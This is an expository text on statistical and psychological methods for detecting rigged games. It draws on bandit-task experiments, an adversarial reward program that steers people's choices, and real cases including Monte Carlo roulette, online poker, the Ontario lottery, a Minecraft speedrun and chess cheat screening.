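In *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning*, Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues (2021) repeated the bandit and tycoon games with 31 adults in a brain scanner. They told participants that the agent acted in 30% of rounds, and asked after each result whether the agent had caused it. They then compared models of the participants' choices by protected exceedance probability, which is the probability that a model is more common in the population than any other model compared, allowing for differences due to chance. A Bayesian model that took λ from how often each person blamed the agent scored 0.82. One that used the announced 30% scored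 0.17, and one that had a separate learning rate for each kind of result in each territory scored 0.001. People therefore seem to have relied more on their own impression of the agent than on the figure the researchers gave them.

The scans suggest that the brain may keep track of both versions of the update. Activity in the dorsal striatum fitted the discounted error, ψ(r − V), better, while activity in the ventral striatum fitted the plain error, r − V.

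### Children who blame the robber but learn as if he weren't there

In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020) gave a version of the game to 90 people aged 7 to 25. Each played 50 rounds in each of three territories. Without interference, the good mine yielded gold 80% of the time and the poor one 20%. In 30% of rounds, a hidden agent intervened. A robber left rocks in both mines, and a millionaire left gold in both. A sheriff made gold and rocks equally likely, according to Cohen and Nussenbaum's *The hidden agent of decision making*. After each result, participants said whether they thought the agent had caused it.

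Participants of all ages sensibly blamed the robber for rocks most often, the sheriff less often and the millionaire rarely. They credited the millionaire with gold most often, then the sheriff, then the robber. Younger participants attributed more results to the agents overall, especially good results. Nobody could have been right every time, because when the good mine produces rocks in the robber's territory, he is responsible in only about 68% of cases.

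The groups differed in how they used these beliefs. Cohen and colleagues fitted seven models, four of them Bayesian, to each age group's choices and compared the models by the same measure as in the scanner study.

| Group (30 people each) | Best-fitting model | Its score | Every other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 7–12 | One learning rate for all results, ignoring the agent | 0.98 | below 0.01 |
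| Adolescents, 13–17 | Bayesian, estimating from results how often the agent acts | 0.89 | below 0.10 |
| Adults, 18–25 | Bayesian, using the person's own rate of blaming the agent | 0.75 | below 0.08 |

Children could therefore recognize that the robber had caused a bad outcome and still lower their estimate of the mine. Their results fit this account. Younger participants learned best in the millionaire's territory, where the good mine seldom produces rocks. In the robber's territory it produces rocks 44% of the time, and a learner who ignores the robber lowers their estimate of the mine each time.

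The score of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98% of the children learned this way. The best model varied from person to person, particularly among younger participants. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that children may have been less sure of their attributions and so given them less weight. The researchers left out 12 other people who had chosen the good mine in 60% of rounds or fewer, so the sample lacks those who learned least.

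The instructions also partly explain why the attributions were sensible. During practice, an experimenter corrected anyone who blamed an agent for something he couldn't do, such as blaming the millionaire for rocks. Participants knew that an agent existed, what he did and in which territory, so they only had to judge whether he had just done it. The card player isn't told that anyone might be interfering, so she has to think of that possibility herself.

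Someone who hadn't heard of the robber couldn't have discovered him from the results alone, because an 80% mine with a robber produces the same pattern of results as a 56% mine without one. The model that best fitted adolescents estimates the robber's activity from results, but only because the robber's existence is built into it.

### Rewards arranged to steer a choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program that tries to make people choose one option, the target, as often as possible. In each round, participants chose the left or right square on a screen and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the program decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't favor the target by assigning it more rewards.

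Training such a program directly on people would take too long, so the researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then trained the adversary against this network. In the real games, the network was given each participant's choices as they were made so that the adversary could predict the next one.

The 157 participants chose the target square in 70% of rounds on average, compared with the 50% that might be expected when both squares have the same number of rewards.

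In simulated games, the adversary often began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player was choosing the target steadily, it assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which she was unlikely to pick that square, so she never saw them. It rewarded the target only occasionally, to save rewards for later, and briefly rewarded it more often if she chose the other square. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unsuccessful try of the other square. Against them, the adversary placed a reward on the other square in the round right after each try.

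This is an adaptive adversary that must commit before observing the current choice, like most of the dealers in the theory. A player who tossed a coin each time would have defeated it, picking the target half the time and earning 25 cents on average, as much as anyone who stayed with either square throughout.

An adversary can steer a player's choices without making her lose. Both squares hold 25 rewards, so a player who always picks the target has no regret against the best single square, even though the adversary got everything it wanted. Methods such as Exp3 protect a player's earnings, but an adversary who profits from which option she picks, as an advertiser might, can still succeed even when her regret is low.

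The attack depended on a good model of the victim. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the imitation of people to choose it only 58% of the time. For the adversary trained on people, the rates were 76% against the imitation and only 55% against Q-learning.

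The study doesn't report asking participants whether they noticed the manipulation, so we can't conclude that they didn't. Some may have suspected a trick and still chosen the target, reasonably, because it seemed to give rewards more often. Participants saw one square give rewards fairly often and the other seldom, which could also happen in an honest game. They didn't see the rewards that would have shown the squares were equally rich.

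Dezfouli and colleagues also tested an oblivious adversary. In each of 350 rounds, people had to press a key if they saw a common signal and hold back if they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the rounds. The adversary could only choose when the rare signals appeared. It spread them out but placed more of them toward the end, when people make more mistakes. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

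In their last experiment, the manipulation was easier to see. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. When the researchers trained it to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The investors saw each repayment only after they had handed over the money.

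*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an auditor to detect this kind of steering from people's choices. The auditor fits a very small neural network to each user's record and calculates the preference it settles into when one option keeps giving no reward. On a log-odds scale, this preference was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under adversarial ones. A value of +1.11 means choosing one option about 75% of the time. The auditor flags users whose preference falls outside the range seen in normal use.

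About 36% of the people George and colleagues studied resisted the steering, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. The proposed audit needs records from honest play for comparison, and a single player doesn't have these. It could also flag someone whose habits changed for an innocent reason.

### Learning traps

The hidden rewards worked because people who had settled on the target seldom tried anything else. The same habit can preserve a false belief even when nobody is manipulating the outcomes. In 2018 the psychologists Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis studied such beliefs, which they called learning traps. Learning traps are the psychological counterpart of the false beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium.

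Rich and Gureckis studied a trap that arises when people pay attention to too few features. Suppose a deck of cards is bad only if it is both red and worn. A player who loses with such decks may decide that all red decks are bad and refuse them. She then never plays with the unworn red decks that would have corrected her, and her rule seems to work because she avoids every bad deck. In the experiments, people readily fell into this trap and often stayed there even when the researchers changed the task in ways that should have helped them escape.

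Fast learners are especially likely to abandon the better option after a few bad results. Suppose the card player knows that cautious play wins 44% of hands. She begins with an estimate of 50% for bold play, whose true rate is 48%, and always plays whichever way looks better. After each bold hand, she moves her estimate toward the result by a fraction α of the difference. If α is 0.2, a loss on the first hand lowers her estimate to 40%, and she never plays boldly again. The chance that she gives up within three hands is about 65%. If α is 0.05, she gives up that soon only if she loses all three, which has a probability of 14%. A smaller α only delays the problem, because a player who never explores will eventually have a losing streak long enough to make her give up bold play.

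The simulated animals in *Predator or provider* do the same. They meet both harmless and dangerous humans, and the more weight they give to their latest encounter, the more likely they are to start avoiding people. Once they avoid people completely, they can't learn that most are harmless. Avoiding people does them no harm if enough humans are dangerous, but otherwise they miss the benefits of staying near them.

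### Expecting too much change

Other people make the opposite mistake and react to changes that haven't happened. *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* (Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2020) studied this with a card game that several later experiments have reused. Participants repeatedly choose one of three decks with different chances of winning. They know that the best deck may change, but not when or how often. They have to stay with a good deck through ordinary bad luck, but switch when another deck becomes the best.

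More paranoid participants were more likely to switch decks, even after a win. This is hard to justify as a response to the evidence. Consider a simpler game with two decks, where the better one wins 80% of the time and the other wins 40%. A win halves the odds that the chosen deck is the worse one. If the player already thought it had at least an even chance of being the better deck, she should now put that chance at two thirds or more. Ignoring what she might learn by trying the other deck, she should switch only if she thinks the better deck is more likely than not to change before the next hand.

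Researchers have repeatedly found that more paranoid people switch choices more often after good results. *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* reports this both for the game with three decks and for a January 2020 version in which participants chose among three possible collaborators instead. *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals* reports the same link in larger samples, with 831 people playing with decks and 707 with collaborators. The beliefs the researchers inferred from the choices did not differ between the two versions.

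Paranoia accounted for about 13% of the variation in switching after wins in the collaborator game of January 2020, but only about 3% in a replication with card decks, *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*. Leaving a winning deck is therefore weak evidence of how paranoid someone is. In the replication, people who firmly held delusion-like beliefs unrelated to persecution also switched more after wins, so this behavior isn't specific to suspicion.

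Researchers who model these choices usually conclude that paranoid people expect the environment to be more volatile than it is. *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia* points out that in many of these tasks no visible agent controls the changes. The switching then reflects a mistaken belief that the environment has changed, but not necessarily a suspicion of cheating. The card game records only which deck a player picks next, so it can't distinguish that belief from that suspicion.

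These are also correlations. A habit of seeing change everywhere could make a person suspicious, suspicion could make her look for change, or something else could cause both.

### Testing people who have had no warning

None of these tasks measures how often people detect cheating on their own. The miners knew about the robber, and the deck players knew the best deck might change. The people who chose between two squares didn't have to give an opinion about the game.

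The mining game could easily become such a test. Researchers could tell participants that the good mine yields gold 80% of the time, say nothing about a robber, and include one in half of the games. Participants could accuse the researchers of tampering at any point, with a reward for being right and a penalty for being wrong. A robber who acts in 30% of rounds lowers the yield to 56%, and an ideal observer could distinguish the two yields with 5% error rates after about 38 digs at the good mine. Cohen and colleagues' participants played 50 rounds in each territory, so a game of that length would provide enough evidence.

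The usual session is too short to detect subtler cheating reliably. If a dealer cuts the player's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, even the best test on 100 hands wrongly flags 16% of honest dealers and misses 16% of crooked ones. Participants who failed to notice the cheating might not have been careless.

The honest games would be essential. Students who watched clips of simulated machines thought about a third of the honest ones looked wrong, and card players may suspect an honest dealer just as readily. Letting players make accusations during play would be much better than asking them afterward whether they noticed anything odd, because that question suggests there was something to notice.

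Participants would also need more money at stake. In the game with two squares, someone who stayed with one square earned 25 cents on top of a fixed payment of 40 cents, which is little reason to keep careful records. Participants also could not refuse a round or pay to check a result, as a suspicious player might want to do.

The scanner study did include one deception about real money. Participants believed that gold added a small amount to their bonus and that rocks reduced it, but everyone received the same $5. They couldn't have worked this out from their results, because they didn't know how much each piece of gold was supposed to be worth.

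## Rigged games that were, or were not, found out from their results

Players in real rigged games had far more at stake than a few cents, and usually nobody had warned them. In the cases described here, the results sometimes made it almost impossible to believe the game was honest, but they were much less useful for working out who had interfered, or how.

### Monte Carlo roulette

In the early 1890s, the newspaper *Le Monaco* published the results of the Monte Carlo roulette tables every week, and the statistician Karl Pearson used them to study chance. The totals looked fair. In one set of 16,019 spins that Quotewise reproduces from his essay, one color came up 50.27% of the time, and an even game would differ from 50% by at least that much in about half of such sets.

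The order of the colors did not look random. If red and black are equally likely on every spin, half of all runs of one color should have length one, a quarter should have length two, and so on. Pearson compared the published runs with these expectations. Quotewise's *Karl Pearson* quotes him as reporting that the runs in one fortnight were nearly ten standard deviations from what they should have been. A pupil found that results like those of a second fortnight should occur once in 5,000 years of continuous play. In a third fortnight, of 7,976 spins, the runs were off by more than four standard deviations, and Pearson put the odds against this at over 263,000 to 1. He concluded that Monte Carlo roulette "is not a scientific game of chance".

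Pearson may have blamed the wrong people. Kucharski, in *The Perfect Bet*, writes that the reporters whom *Le Monaco* paid to watch the tables found it easier to invent the numbers. Thorp, in *A Man for All Markets*, writes that they did this at the end of each day. Mathigon, an educational website, says that Pearson traveled to Monte Carlo and found the journalists drinking in the casino bar. These accounts date from more than a century later and disagree about the details, so the story is plausible but not firmly established.

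According to Mathigon, the colors alternated too often, which fits the explanation that the results were made up. People who make up random sequences commonly alternate too often. A worn or crooked wheel with independent spins can't, because if it gives red with a fixed probability p, it changes color with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half.

Pearson's test rejected the combined assumption that the wheel was fair and the newspaper was accurate, but it could not show which part was false. He could have checked the newspaper by sending someone to write down the numbers at one table for an hour and comparing them with the published ones, since an invented number would match the real one only once in 37 spins on average. Instead, according to another passage on Quotewise, he appealed to the French Academy of Sciences for a report on the color runs of 1892.

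### Two poker sites

On two online poker sites, Absolute Poker and UltimateBet, some accounts could see every player's hidden cards. Other players noticed before the regulator did. A report carried by Information Security News credits members of an online poker community with discovering the cheating at UltimateBet, in which cheaters took more than $6.1 million.

The first clue was that certain accounts won too much. Suppose a player's results have a standard deviation of 100 big blinds (the usual unit of stakes) per hundred hands. Over 3,000 hands, her average then has a standard deviation of about 18. A very good player might expect to win 10 per hundred hands, so someone who wins 100 is nearly five standard deviations above that. But other players notice an account because it has won, so they must consider everyone who could have been that lucky. With 100,000 equally good honest players,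 there is about a 4% chance that at least one would do so well over 3,000 hands, which makes the result suspicious but weak grounds for an accusation.

In 2007, a player who had lost an Absolute Poker tournament asked for its record, and the site sent him a file that included everyone's hidden cards. Players who went through the file saw that the winner had called and folded as if he knew what the others held, which a single tournament's result could not have shown.

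The Kahnawake Gaming Commission, which licensed both sites, could see account records that players could not. It found that the Absolute Poker cheating lasted about six weeks from August 14, 2007, and that the company had deleted logs to hide it, according to Card Player's *Absolute Poker Fined $500,000 for Security Breach*. In a September 2008 statement, reproduced by the Poker Players Alliance (2008), the Commission dated the UltimateBet cheating from about May 2004 to January 2008. In its final decision, quoted in Card Player's *Kahnawake Issues Final Report on Online Poker Scandal*, it changed the dates to June 2003 through December 2007 and counted 23 accounts with 117 usernames. The Commission found one person primarily responsible. As Gaming Intelligence reports, it left criminal guilt for the police to determine and gave them information on 31 people associated with him and the accounts.

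The number of usernames may help explain why the fraud lasted four and a half years. If a cheat's combined results are 20 standard deviations above normal and he divides his play equally among 117 names, each name is less than two standard deviations above normal, and other players see each one as a fairly lucky stranger. The company could link the accounts and had data on every hidden card, so it could have run a much better test at any time.

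### Lottery sellers who won too often

A shopkeeper who checks lottery tickets can tell a customer that a winning ticket has lost, then cash it himself. In 2001, Bob Edmonds, an elderly Ontario man, learned that a clerk who had checked his tickets had claimed his $250,000 prize. The lottery corporation fought him for over three years before settling. Journalists at the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) wondered how many other customers had lost prizes this way, and took the lottery's figures to Jeffrey Rosenthal, who wrote the analysis of the Monty Hall problem discussed earlier.

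Rosenthal (2013), in *Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal*, describes the test. Between 1999 and 2006, Ontario's lotteries paid 5,713 prizes of $50,000 or more, and about 200 went to people who worked in shops that sold tickets. If nobody cheats, sellers should win the same share of prizes as they buy of tickets:

expected wins = 5,713 × (number of sellers × their spending relative to the average adult) / 8,900,000,

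where the last figure is the number of adults in Ontario. The actual number should then follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for a count of many unlikely events, with this average.

The corporation said it knew neither the number of sellers nor what they spent. Rosenthal used 60,000 sellers, the top of a range that a lottery official had given in court. A CBC survey suggested sellers spent at most about 1.5 times as much as the average adult. These figures give an expected count of about 58, which he rounded down to 57. The chance of 200 or more is then less than one in a trillion trillion trillion trillion.

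Rosenthal points out that this probability depends entirely on the expected count. The table recalculates the probability for the figures that came up in the dispute, without rounding the expected count first.

| Sellers | Spending, relative to the average adult | Expected wins | Chance of 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,050 | 1.5 | 35 | below 1 in 10⁴⁸ |
| 60,000 | 1.5 | 58 | about 3 in 10⁴⁸ |
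| 101,000 | 1.9 | 123 | below 1 in 7 billion |
| 140,217 | 1.9 | 171 | about 1 in 60 |
| 140,217 | 2.8 | 252 | over 99.9% |

The last two rows use numbers that don't belong in the formula. The corporation produced the 140,217 figure a few days before the broadcast, and Rosenthal found that it included 39,000 people who had left their jobs. The factor of 2.8 comes from a survey of retailers done for the corporation, and *A Game of Trust* (Marin, 2007) reports that it fell to 1.9 once the researchers allowed for the different spending of owners, managers and employees. Still, the table shows how an extremely small probability can become an ordinary one when two uncertain inputs each change by a factor of about two.

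Marin, who was Ontario's ombudsman, also reports that the corporation paid $44,250 for outside statistical opinions. Some of the experts it hired argued that sellers might prefer games with better odds of a major prize, or that the excess might be within normal chance variation. Marin's own expert agreed that the data were unreliable but thought the corporation could use a calculation like Rosenthal's as a warning that it should act.

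Other comparisons do not depend on the disputed total. Independent convenience stores had about a fifth of the sellers but 101 of the 190 identified insider wins. To win that many honestly, their staff would have had to spend, on average, about four and a half times as much on tickets as other sellers, however many sellers there were.

CTV News' *Review confirms Atlantic lottery sellers win more* reports that shop owners in Atlantic Canada won 44 large prizes over six years, against an expected 3.5. Their employees won 25, against an expected 23.5, and serve as something like a control group. A badly wrong formula for expected wins would probably have missed both figures, so the close match for employees makes the owners' excess harder to dismiss. A lottery official nevertheless said he had found no evidence of wrongdoing.

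Rosenthal's figures suggested that roughly 77 to 143 of the 200 Ontario wins were excess, but investigators had to use ticket records and interviews to find out which ones. In one case, a store owner pleaded guilty to cashing a $5.7 million ticket that belonged to four friends. In another, Marin's report prompted a review of insider wins that led police to a family who had claimed $12.5 million, according to CTV News' *Jail time for family members convicted in 12.5M lotto ticket fraud*. Courts convicted all three of them. Police had to advertise to find the ticket's owners, who turned out to be seven construction workers.

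Nobody has established how much was stolen in total. The Ombudsman of Ontario's *Annual Report 2008-2009* (2009) records that a later audit found insiders had won $198 million over 13 years. This was 3.4% of all winnings claimed at prize offices, twice the share the corporation had first estimated. But the auditors couldn't say whether this was disproportionate, according to CP24's *Ontario may need to consider banning lotto insiders from playing*. The share of money won is also a noisier measure than the number of wins, since the stolen $12.5 million ticket alone made up 6% of the insiders' total.

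Publicity also produced many new suspicions. Marin reports that the lottery's investigators received 591 complaints of retailer fraud within a few months of the broadcast, compared with 64 complaints about retailers and improper prizes in the whole previous fiscal year. They found signs of fraud in only two of the new cases, both involving small amounts. Some customers may have been cheated in ways nobody could prove, but many had probably just lost.

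### A lucky run in Minecraft

In the Minecraft dispute, unlike the lottery case, everyone knew the honest odds because they were written in the game's code. Speedrunners, who try to finish the game as fast as possible, need ender pearls and blaze rods, and getting either depends on luck. Creatures called piglins sometimes give pearls in exchange for gold, and creatures called blazes drop a rod half the time when a player kills them. In December 2020, the volunteer moderators of a speedrunning leaderboard published an analysis of six livestreams by a player known as Dream.

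| Event | Tries | Chance per try | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade that yields pearls | 262 | 4.7% | 12.4 | 42 | 1 in 180 billion |
| Blaze that drops a rod | 305 | 50% | 152.5 | 211 | 1 in 110 billion |

These probabilities overstate the case, because the moderators looked at these streams after people noticed how lucky they were. They might equally have picked other streams, other players or other kinds of luck. Dream also stopped trading when he had enough pearls, so his attempts tended to end on a success. This can bias the results only at the point where the whole record stops, because each new attempt continues the same sequence of independent trades. Similarly, couples who have children until they have a girl do not change the overall share of girls.

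A betting test removes even that concern. A bettor could spread her capital evenly over every possible chance of getting pearls, then bet the proceeds on blaze rods in the same way. These results would multiply her capital by about 6 × 10¹⁷. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an honest game would ever multiply it that much is at most 1 in 6 × 10¹⁷, whatever the stopping rule. To allow for selection, she can divide the 6 × 10¹⁷ by the number of places she might have looked. With 11 possible starting streams, 45 pairs drawn from ten kinds of luck, and 1,000 players, the chance is still below one in a trillion. The moderators made their own allowances and arrived at 1 in 7.5 trillion.

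Dream denied cheating and commissioned a reply from an anonymous author, who put the chance at about 1 in 10 million. The author also argued for including five earlier streams in which Dream's luck had been ordinary. But if somebody changed the odds after those streams, including them only dilutes the evidence.

The moderators rejected his run. In May 2021, Dream said that he had been using a modification that changed these odds, but that he hadn't known it was active at the time. The results had shown almost conclusively that the odds were wrong, but they couldn't show whether he knew, because a player gets the same pearls and rods whether or not he knows about the modification.

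### Screening chess players

Chess programs now play far better than any person, so a player can cheat by using one to choose his moves. Detecting this from his results may take many games. Suppose secret help makes him 200 rating points stronger than his rating, which raises his score against equal opponents from 50% to about 76%. If we ignore draws, Wald's test with 5% error rates needs about 19 games to detect the help. Checking his moves can take fewer games, because each game contains dozens of decisions. If the help raises the share of moves on which he agrees with a strong program from 50% to 60%, the test needs about 130 moves, or four to five games with 30 usable moves each.

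A raw count of agreements can mislead, because in some positions any competent player would find the program's move. Regan (2023), in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, presents a model that predicts how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each legal move. If p₁ is the probability of the program's favorite move, the probability of another move i is

pᵢ = p₁^r, with r = exp[(δᵢ/s)^c].

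Here δᵢ measures how much lower the program rates move i, and s and c describe the player's skill. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines p₁. The model uses no other knowledge of chess. Regan fitted it to in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of similar rating.

For example, suppose a position has three moves, with δ values of 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and c is 1. A player with s = 1 chooses them with probabilities of about 55%, 38% and 7%, and a stronger player with s = 0.5 chooses them with probabilities of about 67%, 33% and 0.03%. The sum of p₁ over all the positions in a tournament is the expected number of agreements, and the sum of p₁(1 − p₁) is the variance if the choices are independent. The screener can then express the player's excess over the expected number as a number of standard deviations, or z-score.

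Screening many players creates another problem. Suppose officials examine 100,000 tournament performances a year, 100 of them by cheats whose help raises their z-score to 4 on average.

| Players flagged above | Honest players flagged | Cheats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,270 | 98 |
| 3 | 135 | 84 |
| 4 | 3 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 16 |

An honest player reaches a z-score of 3 only once in 740 tournaments, yet most players flagged at that level are honest. A threshold of 5 nearly eliminates false alarms but misses five out of six cheats.

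Officials can do better by using a low threshold only to choose whom to test again. If they flag everyone above 2 and then require a score above 3 in the next tournament, they wrongly accuse about three honest players and catch 82 cheats, provided the cheats keep cheating. A single threshold of 4 gives the same number of false accusations but catches only 50 cheats. The second test must use new games, because the players were selected for how suspicious their old ones looked. Officials could also search the player or delay the broadcast of his games, which might yield evidence that doesn't depend on the model.

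These false alarm rates are accurate only if the model's standard deviation is. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the model's value, a threshold of 4 flags about 43 honest players instead of 3. A young player who has improved faster than her rating will also agree with the program more often than the model predicts, tournament after tournament, so repeating the test won't clear her.

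### Frauds missing from the record

Undiscovered frauds leave no record, so these cases can't show what share of rigged games people detect. Suppose investigators expose 18 of 20 crude frauds and 4 of 80 subtle ones, or 22% of the total. If there were 1,000 subtle frauds instead of 80, the same 22 exposed cases could be only about 2% of the total.

The known cases also differ from the unknown ones. Cheats who take a lot quickly, or use one account, are easier to catch. Many cases surface for reasons other than a test of the results, such as Edmonds's complaint or the file that Absolute Poker sent out. Even the confirmed thefts by lottery sellers are a selected group. In the Ombudsman of Ontario's *Edited transcript of press conference by Ombudsman André Marin* (2007), Marin said that in 90 days his investigators had pieced together five cases worth about $15 million, while insiders had won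 about $100 million in all. The lottery's records were too poor to show how much of the rest was won honestly.

False alarms can also go unrecorded. A player rarely publishes her figures if she suspects a casino, studies her results and finds nothing wrong, or if she wrongly accuses an honest dealer and walks out. A collection of famous accusations therefore doesn't show how often such accusations are right.

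One way to estimate the rate of fraud is to test people whether or not anyone suspects them. The California lottery sends undercover investigators to present fake winning tickets in shops and see who tries to keep the prize. The investigators know the true value of each ticket, so they don't have to infer theft from an excess of wins. According to the Ombudsman's annual report, 18% of retailers failed. If the lottery chose the shops at random, that figure estimates the share of retailers who would steal a winning ticket when given the chance. If it chose shops that customers had complained about, the figure is probably too high for retailers in general.

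Another way to estimate the total number of frauds is to compare two independent methods of detection. Suppose statistical screening finds 20 frauds, tip-offs find 30, and 6 frauds appear on both lists. Screening caught 6 of the 30 frauds that tip-offs revealed, or a fifth. If it also caught a fifth of all frauds, the total is about 100. But crude frauds are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The estimate also leaves out frauds that neither method could detect.
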